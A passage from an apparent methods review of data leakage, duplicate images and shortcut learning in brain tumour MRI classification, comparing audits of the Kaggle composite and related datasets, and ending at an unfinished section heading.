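Separating the validation patients in step 5 matters as much as separating the test patients. If validation slices come from the training patients, a model can score well by memorising those patients, and the settings chosen may not be the best for new patients. This may have happened when Alemayehu chose the layer sizes and learning rate of a small CNN by five-fold cross-validation on the Kaggle composite without grouping the images by patient. *Comment on Rastogi et al* (2026), a published criticism of another study on Kaggle data, says that patients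 should be kept separate and that all tuning and preprocessing should take place inside the training folds.

Researchers with enough computing time can use nested cross-validation, as Yagis and colleagues did. They split each training portion into inner folds, used these to choose the settings, then trained on the whole portion and tested the model on the outer fold.

### When the identifiers are missing

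The Kaggle composite has no patient identifiers, but researchers can recover many of them because most of its tumour images come from Figshare, whose slices do have identifiers. Duong and colleagues reduced every image to 64 × 64 pixels and compared it with all 3,064 Figshare slices in eight orientations (every quarter turn and mirror image). If the best match had a correlation of at least 0.95, they assigned that slice's patient identifier to the image. This identified the patient for 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images.

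The number of matches found depends heavily on the details of the matching. Vangala and colleagues used a similar method with a threshold of 0.98 and do not mention searching through orientations. They traced only 201 of the 1,600 official test images to Figshare, while Duong and colleagues traced 917, all but two of which come from patients who also appear in the training part. The main reason for the difference is probably that many Figshare slices are in the composite as mirror images. Vangala and colleagues also warn that the Figshare files store pixels column by column, so a program that reads them row by row will find no matches and give no error message.

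After matching, Duong and colleagues put all images of the same patient, and all detected copies of an image, in the same group. This gave 754 groups, the largest with 84 images, and they assigned each group to a single fold.

This still leaves 554 tumour images and all 1,800 tumour-free images without a known patient. A search for copies can keep near-identical images among these together, but two slices from different parts of the same head may still end up in different folds. File names or file order may also help, since slices of one scan often follow each other. A stricter option is to test only on images with a known patient and train on the rest. That gives a clean test of tumour type but leaves the tumour-free class untested.

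The shuffled-label test reveals patient overlap only if all slices from a patient receive the same random label, so it cannot replace the missing patient identifiers. If each image gets its own random label, slices from one patient will have conflicting labels, and even a network that recognises the patient will score no better than chance.

Repeating an image-level split does not remove patient overlap. Chidambaram and Venugopal note that the composite dataset lacks patient identifiers, and to address this they added five-fold cross-validation on its training images, which gave a mean accuracy of 98.92 percent with a standard deviation of 0.17. The small spread shows that the score is repeatable, but every fold probably has the same overlap, so all five scores would be too high by a similar amount. Researchers who cannot recover the identifiers should describe their result as image-level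 accuracy and make no claim about new patients.

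## Checking for duplicate images within and between datasets

Patient overlap involves different slices of the same head, but public collections can also contain the same slice more than once, because curators have merged earlier collections that already shared images. The copies often differ slightly because someone has resized one, saved it again or changed its brightness. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the network is tested on an image it has already learned from.

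Two audits from autumn 2026 searched the four-class Kaggle composite for duplicate images, and their results seem to conflict. Vangala and colleagues removed the duplicates from the test data, and the scores of nine networks hardly changed. Asare removed the duplicates and also the images of patients who appear in the training data, and the accuracy of six networks fell by about four percentage points.

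### How to find a copy

The simplest check is a byte hash such as MD5, which turns any file into a 128-bit number. Identical files always give the same number and different files practically never do, so a program can find every identical file in a large collection within seconds. But changing a single byte changes the number, so MD5 misses resized or re-saved copies. Asare hashed the decoded grey values instead of the file, which also catches copies in other file formats as long as the pixels are the same. This method found 288 groups of identical images in the composite, containing 626 images in total.

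A perceptual hash can match images that differ slightly. One common version, the difference hash, shrinks the image to 9 × 8 grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 8 bits per row and 64 in total. Resizing or recompressing an image flips only a few bits, so a common default is to treat two images as copies if their hashes differ in at most five bits.

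Two random 64-bit strings would differ in five or fewer bits only about once in two trillion pairs. Medical scans are far from random, because they all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position on a dark background. To test the effect of this similarity, Vangala and colleagues ran the difference hash on a public set of children's chest X-rays with 5,216 training and 624 test images. It flagged 93 percent of the test images as copies of training images, although neither MD5 nor a direct pixel comparison found any. On the composite, the same hash flagged 63 percent of the test images, more than twice as many as the pixel comparison.

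That comparison uses normalised cross-correlation. A program shrinks both images to small thumbnails of the same size and lists their grey values as *a*₁, …, *a*_d and *b*₁, …, *b*_d. With *ā* and *b̄* as the two averages, the correlation is

ρ = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √[Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σᵢ (*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²].

The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated patterns. For example, an image might have four pixels of brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40. Doubling the contrast and then adding 40 units of brightness gives 60, 80, 100 and 120, and the correlation with the original is exactly 1. If the last two pixels of the original swap places instead, the correlation drops to 0.8.

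Vangala and colleagues used thumbnails of 64 × 64 pixels, so *d* is 4,096. Comparing 1,600 test images with 5,600 training images takes almost nine million correlations, but a computer can calculate them all in one matrix multiplication. A dataset of this size doesn't need a faster, cruder method.

Each method misses some kinds of copy.

| Difference between the two images | MD5 of the file | Hash of the pixels | Perceptual hash | Correlation |
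|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | found | found | found | found |
| Same pixels, different file format | missed | found | found | found |
| Resized, recompressed or brightened | missed | missed | usually found | usually found |
| Mirrored or turned by 90 degrees | missed | missed | usually missed | usually missed |
| Neighbouring slices of one patient | missed | missed | sometimes flagged | sometimes flagged |

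A program can find mirrored and rotated copies by comparing each image in all eight orientations, as Duong and colleagues did when they recovered patient identifiers. Neither audit reports doing this in its search for duplicates, so both may have missed such copies.

Asare combined two of the methods, first using a perceptual hash to find 8,922 pairs of images whose hashes differed in at most six bits, then keeping the pairs whose 56 × 56 thumbnails had a correlation of at least 0.95. This left 5,786 pairs, so about a third of the hash's candidates were different images. Using the hash first saves time, but any copies it misses are never checked by correlation.

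False matches do more damage when researchers group matching images before a split. If image A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, so a few false matches can join unrelated groups. When Asare grouped images by hash alone, 1,500 training images fell into one group, leaving only 180 images for validation. With the correlation check, the largest group had 64 images and the validation set had 1,093.

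### Choosing and reporting a threshold

Any two scans of the same body part correlate strongly. Vangala and colleagues found each test image's highest correlation with any training image. The median of these values was 0.919 for the composite and 0.900 for the chest X-rays, so with a threshold of 0.90, about half of the X-ray test images would count as copies.

In the composite, a second cluster of test images has a best match close to 1, while the X-rays have no such cluster. The threshold should lie between the main group and this cluster. Vangala and colleagues chose 0.98, which flagged 460 test images. Raising it to 0.995 still flagged 432, so the count depends little on the exact value in this range.

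The X-ray check is partly circular, because the evidence that this set is free of duplicates comes from MD5 and from the correlation itself. But MD5 found no copies and no correlation reached 0.98, so it is hard to believe that 93 percent of the X-ray test images are copies, as the difference hash indicated. The check therefore shows that the difference hash is unreliable on such images.

A duplicate rate is hard to interpret without the settings used to compute it. Researchers should state which image orientations they compared and the thumbnail size, because smaller thumbnails blur the differences between images and raise the correlation. They should also report the count at several thresholds, the number of byte-identical files as a lower bound, and the result on a collection without duplicates. They should inspect a sample of pairs just above and just below the threshold. Publishing the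 list of flagged files lets others check the result and remove the same images.

The right threshold also depends on its purpose. A low threshold is safer for splitting the data, because wrongly keeping two similar slices together does little harm as long as the groups do not chain together into larger ones. It makes a published duplicate rate misleading, however, because it counts neighbouring slices as copies.

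### What the two audits found

Both audits compared the composite's official test folder with its training folder. Vangala and colleagues also examined SARTAJ, which has its own official split.

| | Composite, Vangala and colleagues | Composite, Asare | SARTAJ, Vangala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,600 | 5,616 | 2,870 |
| Test images | 1,600 | 1,600 | 394 |
| Test images byte-identical to a training image | 0 | not reported | 88 (22.3%) |
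| Test images with a near-duplicate in training | 460 (28.8%) | 569 (35.6%) | 259 (65.7%) |
| Test images traced to a Figshare patient | 201 | 305 | 28 |
| Of these, patient also in training | 192 (95.5%) | 296 (97.0%) | 28 (100%) |

The two counts of near-duplicates in the composite differ by 109 images. Asare's lower threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.98, probably explains much of the difference. For SARTAJ, only 135 of the 394 official test images have no near-duplicate in the training folder, so accuracy on this split mostly measures how well a network recognises near-duplicates of its training images.

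In every column, more than 95 percent of the traced test images come from patients who are also in the training data, even though the audits traced different numbers of images. Patient overlap is therefore a larger problem than duplicate images.

A search for duplicates can also reveal wrong labels. Asare found ten pairs of near-duplicates in the composite where the two images had different labels, so at least one label in each pair must be wrong. Ten pairs is a small number among 7,216 images, but this method can only find wrong labels on images that have a near-duplicate.

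### Why one audit found a drop in accuracy and the other did not

Vangala and colleagues trained each network on the composite's training folder from three random starting points. They then scored it on all 1,600 test images and again on the 1,140 left after they removed the copies. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent. Its last column is for a test on SARTAJ images outside the composite.

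| Network | All test images | Without the 460 copies | SARTAJ images outside the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small custom CNN | 58.9 | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.2 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 89.3 |
| VGG-16 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 94.8 | 94.9 | 90.3 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 94.8 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
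| ConvNeXt-T | 95.0 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

Removing the duplicate images raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the three weakest networks, and the other six changed by at most 0.3 points.

Removing the copies would not have lowered accuracy much, even for a network that had memorised all of them. Suppose a share *f* of the test images are copies, and a network with accuracy *a* labels every copy correctly. All its errors are then among the other images, so removing the copies lowers its accuracy by (1 − *a*) × *f* / (1 − *f*). For an accuracy of 95 percent and a share of 28.75 percent, the drop is 2.0 percentage points. The drop shrinks as accuracy rises, so this kind of test is less informative for networks with higher scores.

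The best networks did not show even this drop, so their error rate must have been about the same on the copies as on the other images. Vangala and colleagues suggest that 12 passes through the training data, with random cropping, may have been too few for memorisation. Alternatively, the copies may be harder images, which would hide any benefit from having seen them before. They tested this with two models that match images to text and had not trained on any of these collections. BiomedCLIP, which specialises in medical images, separated tumour from no tumour more accurately on the copies than on the rest (89.1 against 85.6 percent). The general-purpose CLIP was less accurate on the copies (86.5 against 96.6 percent). Because the two models gave opposite results, the test did not settle whether the copies are harder.

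Asare's six networks were two CNNs (EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny) and four transformers. Their accuracy was between 94.5 and 95.6 percent on all 1,600 test images, and between 90.3 and 91.7 percent on the 773 images with neither a near-duplicate nor a known patient in the training folder.

Asare does not give the accuracy after removing only the duplicates, but the published counts narrow it down. EfficientNetV2-M made 71 errors on the full test set and 67 on the clean images, so it made four on the 827 images Asare excluded. It made only one error on the Figshare images, which include every image excluded because of a shared patient. It therefore made 67 or 68 errors on the images without near-duplicates.

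| Test images | Number | Errors of EfficientNetV2-M | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,600 | 71 | 95.6% |
| Without near-duplicates | 1,031 | 67 or 68 | 93.4–93.5% |
| Without near-duplicates and shared patients | 773 | 67 | 91.3% |

By the same calculation, the duplicates alone account for 1.5 to 2.3 points of the drop in the other five networks, and removing the shared patients accounts for the rest. Asare's networks labelled almost every copy correctly, and EfficientNetV2-M's loss of about 2.1 points is close to the maximum of 2.4 that the formula gives for its accuracy and share of copies.

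Vangala and colleagues may have seen no such loss because they used a different score. Gliomas account for 63 of EfficientNetV2-M's 71 errors. If most copies belong to the other three classes, removing them raises the share of gliomas in the test set, which lowers accuracy even if the network recognises each class as well as before. Balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, would hardly change. Neither audit reports how many copies each class has, so this explanation is untested. The audits also used different networks, training procedures and thresholds.

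The drop from removing shared patients is easier to explain. This step excluded 296 of the 305 test images that Asare had matched to Figshare, leaving at most nine in the clean set. The networks had been right on 98 to 99.7 percent of the Figshare images, so removing the overlap also removed the easiest part of the test. The drop of about four points therefore reflects both the loss of an unfair advantage and a change in the mix of images.

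A cleaner experiment would keep the test images the same and change only the training data, as Li and Oluwadare did when they studied patient overlap.

### Accuracy by source

Asare traced the composite's images to their original collections, and so could also score the networks separately for each source. The ranges in the table cover all nine of Asare's training runs, including three extra runs with other image sizes or settings.

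| Source of the test image | Images | Accuracy across nine runs | Errors of EfficientNetV2-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figshare | 305 | 98.4–99.7% | 1 |
| No match in any source | 636 | 98.3–99.4% | 7 |
| Br35H | 487 | 91.4–92.8% | 38 |
| SARTAJ | 172 | 77.9–86.6% | 25 |

The accuracy of a single network varied by as much as 21 points between sources, while the six main networks were within about one point of each other on the full test set. A composite accuracy of 95 percent is an average of very different results, and it would change if the curator mixed the sources in different proportions.

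The result for Br35H is odder than the table suggests, because EfficientNetV2-M misclassified at least 30 of the 41 test gliomas that match Br35H. Of the 487 test images matched to that dataset, 391 show no tumour, and the network labelled every tumour-free test image correctly. All 38 errors are therefore among the other 96 images, which the composite labels as tumours. The network made only eight errors on meningiomas and pituitary tumours in the entire test set, so at least 30 of the 38 must be gliomas.

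Br35H has no glioma label, so these labels must have come from somewhere else, and some may be wrong. The images may also look unlike the gliomas in the training folder, where only 18 of 1,400 match Br35H. Some of the matches may be false, because they were found with a perceptual hash and not checked pixel by pixel. A radiologist could check the labels by looking at the 41 images.

Other results point to the same group of difficult images. All six of Asare's main networks misclassified the same 52 test images. Uthra and Sivashankari (2026), in *Query-guided learning for efficient and interpretable multi-class brain tumor classification in MRI*, trained a combination of four networks on the composite and report 95.5 percent accuracy on its test folder, with 71 of the 72 errors on gliomas. Chidambaram and Venugopal's network made only three errors on 1,600 test images. If those were the same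 images, it must have reproduced the labels of dozens of images that every other network misclassified.

The difference between folders also explains why Asare's validation accuracy, at 98.3 to 99.4 percent, was 2.8 to 4.1 points higher than test accuracy. The test folder has a larger share of the difficult tumour images from SARTAJ and Br35H. Overlap alone should have made validation accuracy lower than test accuracy. Asare took the validation images from the training folder and kept near-duplicates and known patients together when splitting it, but the test folder still overlapped with the training data.

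Undetected patient overlap may also have raised the validation scores. Asare matched 305 test images to Figshare and found no source for 636. The total, 941, is close to the 917 that Duong and colleagues traced to Figshare, so most of the unmatched images are probably Figshare slices in another orientation. Accuracy was similar on the matched and unmatched images, which fits this explanation. If it is right, Asare's validation set and the 773 "clean" test images still contain slices from patients in the training data.

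The accuracy of 90 to 92 percent on the clean images could overestimate accuracy on new patients, because some overlap remains. It could also be an underestimate, because images with doubtful labels from SARTAJ and Br35H make up a larger share of the clean set than of the whole test folder.

### SARTAJ and Navoneel as external tests

To measure the overlap between datasets, Vangala and colleagues compared whole collections with the same correlation method and threshold.

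| Dataset | Compared with | Byte-identical | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARTAJ, 3,264 images | Composite | 2,670 (81.8%) | 2,705 (82.9%) |
| Navoneel, 253 images | Composite | 66 (26.1%) | 123 (48.6%) |
| Navoneel, 253 images | SARTAJ | 0 | 98 (38.7%) |

If researchers train on the composite and test on all of SARTAJ, about four in five test images are copies of images in the composite. The Navoneel set is a poor external test for networks trained on either of the larger collections. After removing the copies, Vangala and colleagues had 559 SARTAJ and 130 Navoneel images left.

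Balanced accuracy on the 559 SARTAJ images was on average 3.0 points lower than on the composite's own test folder. According to the paper's text, three networks did better on SARTAJ, but in its table only ResNet-18 did. The other eight scored 1.2 to 9.8 points lower. For EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-T, the standard deviation across the three starting points was more than seven points, so small differences between SARTAJ scores mean little.

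The composite's curator chose which SARTAJ images to include, so the ones left out are also not a random sample of new scans. The curator doubted SARTAJ's glioma labels, so some of the networks' errors may be errors in the labels.

Vangala and colleagues also tested in the other direction, training six CNNs on the Navoneel set to detect tumours, with 76 of its images held out. Mean balanced accuracy was 74.5 percent on the held-out images, 67.3 percent on the composite's test folder and 56.5 percent on the cleaned SARTAJ images, where guessing gives 50. Other groups have reported 96 percent or more on the Navoneel set, though Vangala and colleagues might have got better results with a training schedule designed for such a small set.

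### BDNeuro-MRI

*BDNeuro-MRI* (2026) seems a safer choice because its contributors name Epic & CSCR Hospital in Bangladesh as the source of its images. It contains 5,941 contrast-enhanced T1 images in the same four classes as the composite. The contributors call it "leakage-free" because they removed exact and near-duplicates with MD5 and a perceptual hash and confirmed that its training, validation and test sets share no images.

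This description covers duplicates within the dataset but not overlap with other public collections. The contributors kept no patient identifiers, so other researchers cannot check whether the three parts share patients.

Asare compared all 5,941 images in *BDNeuro-MRI* with the composite, using the same two steps as before. The hash identified 4,456 candidates, and the correlation confirmed 4,266 of them as near-duplicates, or 71.8 percent of the dataset. No image occurred twice within *BDNeuro-MRI*, which agrees with its contributors' description.

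One collection may have taken the shared images from the other, or both may have used a third source; the overlap does not show which. Comparing the 4,266 images with Figshare would help, because the Figshare slices are documented as coming from two hospitals in China. Asare reports only the comparison with the composite.

The 1,675 images without a near-duplicate served as Asare's external test. The networks were unchanged from the earlier tests.

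| Network | Type | Accuracy on the composite's test folder | Accuracy on the 1,675 images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 95.3% | 95.0% | −0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | CNN | 95.0% | 93.1% | −1.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | CNN | 95.6% | 93.0% | −2.6 |
| DINOv2-L | Transformer | 94.8% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| Swin-V2-S | Transformer | 94.5% | 86.0% | −8.5 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | Transformer | 95.4% | 77.6% | −17.8 |

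After correction for multiple comparisons, no two networks differed significantly on the composite, but 12 of the 15 pairs did on the external images. Results on the composite's test folder therefore poorly predicted which network would do best on other data. MedSigLIP-448, pretrained on medical images and text, had the highest accuracy of the six networks on Asare's validation images and the lowest on the external ones. It recognised only 68 percent of the gliomas and 67 percent of the pituitary tumours, and was often highly confident when wrong.

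Combining the six networks helped only if the combination did not depend on the validation data. A plain average of their probabilities classified 95.0 percent of the external images correctly, as good as the best single network. A weighted average, with weights chosen on the validation images, gave MedSigLIP-448 a weight of 0.71 and classified 78.3 percent correctly.

The mix of classes also changed, with gliomas making up 51 percent of the external images and 25 percent of the composite's test folder. This had little effect on the accuracy of the two CNNs, which is close to their balanced accuracy of 93.6 and 93.1 percent on the external images. When Asare also removed every image that the hash had flagged but the correlation had not confirmed, 1,485 images remained and accuracy fell by a further 0.3 to 0.9 points.

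These results are weaker evidence than a test on patients from a new hospital would be. Asare calls the test "partially independent". An image without a near-duplicate in the composite can still be a neighbouring slice from one of the same patients, and nobody can rule this out without patient identifiers. Such cases are likely because almost three quarters of the dataset is in the composite. The CNNs' drop of 2 to 3 points may therefore understate the drop on new patients.

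MedSigLIP-448 correctly labelled about 99 percent of the overlapping images in the composite's test folder. If it had done the same on the 4,266 near-duplicates, its accuracy on all of *BDNeuro-MRI* would have been about 93 percent. Without the duplicate check, the test would then have shown a loss of between two and three points instead of almost 18.

### A possible earlier release of the same dataset

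Something similar may have happened in another study from 2026. Uthra and Sivashankari trained their networks on the composite and tested them on a Mendeley Data dataset that they describe as external. It has about 11,148 contrast-enhanced T1 images in the same four classes, of which they used the 1,857 in its test folder. Accuracy was 93.86 percent, only 1.6 points below the 95.5 percent on the composite's test folder. They attribute the small drop to differences between hospitals and scanners.

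This dataset is probably an earlier release of *BDNeuro-MRI*. Uthra and Sivashankari credit it to M. I. K. Hira and colleagues, and Asare names Hira as the first author of *BDNeuro-MRI*. Both are on Mendeley Data and have the same four classes and type of scan. According to its description, *BDNeuro-MRI* was also rebuilt from an earlier release by removing exact and near-duplicates. But the description does not give the size of that release, so the match is still an inference.

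If it is correct, the clean-up removed about 5,200 images, or 47 percent of the earlier release. Since 71.8 percent of the later release is in the composite, a large part of the 1,857 test images would probably be there too. Uthra and Sivashankari do not mention comparing the two datasets. They write that they saw no duplicates between the parts of the composite, although both audits found hundreds.

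Their network's recall for gliomas was 0.84 on the Mendeley images and 0.82 on the composite's test folder, and its recall for pituitary tumours and tumour-free scans was 0.99 or 1.00 on both. Either copied images or a network that works equally well on new data would produce such similar figures. Comparing the 1,857 images with the composite would take minutes and show which explanation is correct.

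### Copies that the documentation reveals

Sometimes a dataset's description is enough to show an overlap. Emran, Akter and Al Shiam (2025) published a two-class collection of about 10,000 images under the same title as the Kaggle composite, *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*. They state that many of its tumour images come from another public dataset, *Brain Tumor Data* (Ghaffar, 2024). Anyone who trains on one of these two datasets and tests on the other will therefore reuse images. Ghaffar names neither a hospital nor an earlier collection in the dataset's short description, and the documentation of the two datasets does not show whether Ghaffar's images also occur in the Kaggle composite.

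Other collections contain near-duplicates by design. The contributors to *Multi-Sequence MRI Dataset for AI-Driven Brain Tumor Analysis Applications* produced its 6,606 images by augmenting 542 original slices from 90 people. Each of the 305 original tumour slices has about 13 versions. If researchers randomly assign 80 percent of the images to training, practically every test image will have another version of itself in the training data. For a tumour image with 12 other versions, the chance that none of them is in the training data is about one in 240 million.

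A correlation check may miss augmented copies of an image if they were rotated or stretched. A sound split therefore needs the original slices. If a dataset provides only augmented images, with no record of which original each came from, a random split cannot give a meaningful accuracy.

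## Testing whether the network uses something other than the tumour

Even if no patient or copied image appears in both training and test data, a classifier can score well without recognising tumours by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives examples from other fields, such as pen marks on photographs of skin lesions and chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapse they have already diagnosed, so a network that relies on drains does poorly on undiagnosed patients.

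### How the source can give away the diagnosis

In the four-class Kaggle composite, the most obvious possible shortcut is the collection an image came from. Asare matched 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images to Br35H, but only 96 of the 1,200 tumour images. A program that labelled every Br35H image "no tumour" and every other image "tumour" would be right on 97.8 percent of the tumour-free images and 92.0 percent of the tumour images. Its balanced accuracy would be 94.9 percent, without using any information about the brain. A network could learn this rule because the training folder has a similar make-up.

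A network is not told which collection an image came from, but differences in sharpness, brightness and cropping can reveal it. A breast MRI experiment shows how much this can undermine a classifier. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) took all its malignant slices from one collection and all its negative slices from another. It split the data by patient, trained two networks and tested them on a third collection.

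| Training data | Network | Accuracy | Malignant slices recognised | Negative slices flagged as malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source per class | WaveViT-Small | 50.5% | 99.9% | about 99% |
| One source per class | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.7% | 99.5% | about 94% |
| Sources mixed within each class | WaveViT-Small | 84.6% | 96.5% | about 27% |

The last column follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Networks trained with one source per class classified nearly every image as malignant, so splitting the data by patient did not prevent this failure. In the composite, the link between source and label is weaker because some tumour-free images also come from SARTAJ. A network trained on the composite would probably lose less accuracy on new data, but the breast experiment can't be used to estimate how much less.

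### Predicting the label from the file alone

Vangala and colleagues tested how well images could be classified using only file properties that do not describe anatomy. For each image they recorded the width and height in pixels, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and JPEG quantisation tables. These tables set how coarsely detail is rounded off during compression, so they give a clue to the software and settings that produced the file. The researchers then trained gradient-boosted trees on the training folder and scored them on the test folder. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before.

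| Model | Balanced accuracy, tumour or no tumour |
|---|---|
| File properties only | 95.9% |
| File properties and overall brightness | 96.6% |
| Small custom CNN | 83.0% |
| Eight pretrained networks | 96.5–98.9% |

Using file properties instead of the scan itself, the trees nearly matched the pretrained ResNet-18 (96.5 percent) and ResNet-50 (96.7 percent). A balanced accuracy of 96 percent for detecting tumours in the composite is therefore no evidence that a network recognises them. The best network had an error rate of 1.1 percent, against 4.1 percent for the trees, so it must have used information that the file properties lack. That information could come from the tumour or from more detailed traces of the source.

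File properties were much less useful for naming the tumour type. On all four classes, the trees had a balanced accuracy of 65.2 percent using file properties alone and 83.0 percent with overall brightness added, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The pretrained networks scored between 86.2 and 95.0 percent. Brightness does not depend only on the source of the image, because contrast agent makes some tumours brighter.

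The test measures what information is available but does not show whether a network uses it. The networks did not receive the file properties, because the software first decodes every image and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. They could only detect traces of the source that remained in the pixels, such as blur from enlarging a small image. Pixels can also contain traces that the file properties do not capture, so Vangala and colleagues overstate the file score when they call it an upper bound on the non-anatomical signal.

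To check that the method does not give high scores on every dataset, Vangala and colleagues also ran it on the children's chest X-rays from their duplicate search. File properties alone gave a balanced accuracy of 99.2 percent in five-fold cross-validation within the training folder, but 49.6 percent on the official test folder, no better than guessing. The training files evidently differ by diagnosis in a way that the test files do not, so a network that had learned traces of these differences would gain nothing from them on the test folder.

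In the composite, the file differences are the same in both folders, so a network can score higher on the official test by learning them. The file test should therefore use the same split as the network. It takes minutes and needs no graphics processor, and Vangala and colleagues recommend that every paper report it.

### Hiding part of the image

Masking tests whether a network still works when part of the image is hidden. Two studies used it on brain tumour classifiers and got results that seem to conflict, partly because they hid different parts.

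Asare separated the head from the empty space around it by smoothing each image, keeping the largest bright region and filling its holes. Asare calls this region the brain, but on an ordinary scan it also includes the skull and scalp, so "background" means everything outside the head. Li and Oluwadare used experts' outlines to separate the tumour from everything else in the Figshare slices, so the part without the tumour includes the rest of the brain.

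| Study | Part of the image left visible | Training images | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asare | Head | Full images | 93.2–94.6% | 25% |
| Asare | Outside the head | Full images | 25.8–40.3% | 25% |
| Asare, frozen features | Outside the head | Outside the head | 84.1–88.5% | 25% |
| Li and Oluwadare | Everything except the tumour | Full images | 80–93% | 33% |
| Li and Oluwadare | Tumour | Full images | 36–48% | 33% |

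Asare's scores are accuracies on four classes, and those of Li and Oluwadare are balanced accuracies on three tumour types.

Asare's fine-tuned networks lost only 0.4 to 1.3 points when the space outside the head was blacked out, so they did not need it. When only that space was visible, most of them did little better than guessing.

The background of the images contains a lot of information about the label. In a frozen-feature test, Asare used three pretrained networks without adjusting them to brain scans. Each network turned an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a simple classifier, logistic regression, learned to predict the class from them. Unlike the fine-tuned networks, these classifiers trained on images of the background alone, and they classified up to 88.5 percent of the test images correctly.

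This information could also come from the shape of the head. Blacking out the head leaves a hole of that shape, which shows whether the slice is axial, coronal or sagittal and roughly how high it lies. Pituitary tumours appear only near the base of the brain, so the height of a slice is a clue to tumour type. Shape can be informative in other diseases too. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), networks reached 69.5 percent accuracy on scans reduced to pure black and white at one brightness cut-off, compared with 72.3 percent on the full scans. At two lower cut-offs they scored about 52 percent. Overlap between the composite's training and test folders may also have helped Asare's classifiers, because a copied image has the same background.

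Li and Oluwadare's results suggest that their networks used the brain tissue around the tumour. The networks still recognised most tumour types when the tumour was hidden, but did only slightly better than guessing when only the tumour was visible. Using the surrounding tissue is not necessarily a shortcut, since Cheng and colleagues showed in 2015 that it helps to identify a tumour, and a large tumour also pushes the rest of the brain aside. The test also cannot rule out that the networks recognised the patient or the scanner.

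The hole itself may also give the network a clue, because it still shows where the tumour was and how large it was. A gap at the base of the brain, for example, suggests a pituitary tumour. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, found a clear case of this in eye photographs. They trained a network to detect glaucoma from images that showed only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network had apparently learned to use the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

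Masked images are also unlike anything in the training data. The tumours in Asare's outlined test images fill on average 1.6 percent of the picture, so a tumour-only image is almost entirely black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out pixels can itself bias the result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that such inputs can cause erratic predictions and inflated confidence. A score near 25 percent on four equally sized classes may only mean that the network assigned nearly every masked image to the same class. Asare's networks scored high on the tumour and low on the background, while Li and Oluwadare's did the reverse. In both studies, the low scores are therefore weaker evidence than the high ones.

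When part of an image is masked, accuracy can drop either because information is missing or because masked images are unfamiliar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which addresses this problem by retraining the network on masked images. But the retrained network's accuracy shows what can be learned from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used.

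The best design combines both approaches. Sourget and colleagues trained separate networks on full chest X-rays, on X-rays without the lungs and on the lungs alone, then tested each network on every version. A network achieved an AUC of 0.74 for detecting pneumonia from images with a box over the lungs, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's age, sex and the direction of the X-ray. The networks trained on full X-rays also did better on X-rays without the lungs than on the lungs alone.

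They then asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This makes it more likely that the networks used something unrelated to the disease. Sourget and colleagues nevertheless describe masking as a way to assess the risk of a shortcut, not to prove one. Nobody has published a similar reader test for brain tumour slices with the tumour hidden, and a radiologist might do well on those because the position is so informative.

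### Predicting the source from the network's features

If a network's features reveal which collection an image came from, the network could use that information for its diagnosis. Asare tested this on 860 tumour images from the validation and test data that matched either Figshare or SARTAJ. Asare had to leave out tumour-free images because nearly all come from a single source. Asare extracted each image's features from the last layers of a fine-tuned network and trained a logistic regression on them to predict the source, using five-fold cross-validation.

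Always answering "Figshare" would identify the source of 71.4 percent of these images correctly. Predictions from the six networks' features were right for between 82.3 percent (ViT-L/16) and 86.4 percent (MedSigLIP-448). Tumour type does not explain the gain, because Figshare supplies most of the images of each of the three types, and a program given only the type would still answer "Figshare" every time.

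The features therefore contain information about the source, but some of it may be harmless. Figshare has only contrast-enhanced T1 slices and SARTAJ mixes several sequences, so a network could partly tell them apart by sequence, which is a real property of the scan. Asare does not mention keeping each patient's slices in the same fold of this cross-validation, and splitting them across folds may have raised the scores. The test also does not show whether the final layer, which turns features into a diagnosis, uses the information about the source.

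If a network relies on an image's source, it should do worse on other data. MedSigLIP-448 had the most source information in its features and lost the most accuracy on the *BDNeuro-MRI* images, while ViT-L/16 had the least and lost the least. Asare suggests that source information and the loss of accuracy are connected, but the other four networks do not fit this pattern well. The rank correlation over all six is about 0.49, which could easily arise by chance with so few networks.

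### Checking heatmaps against expert outlines

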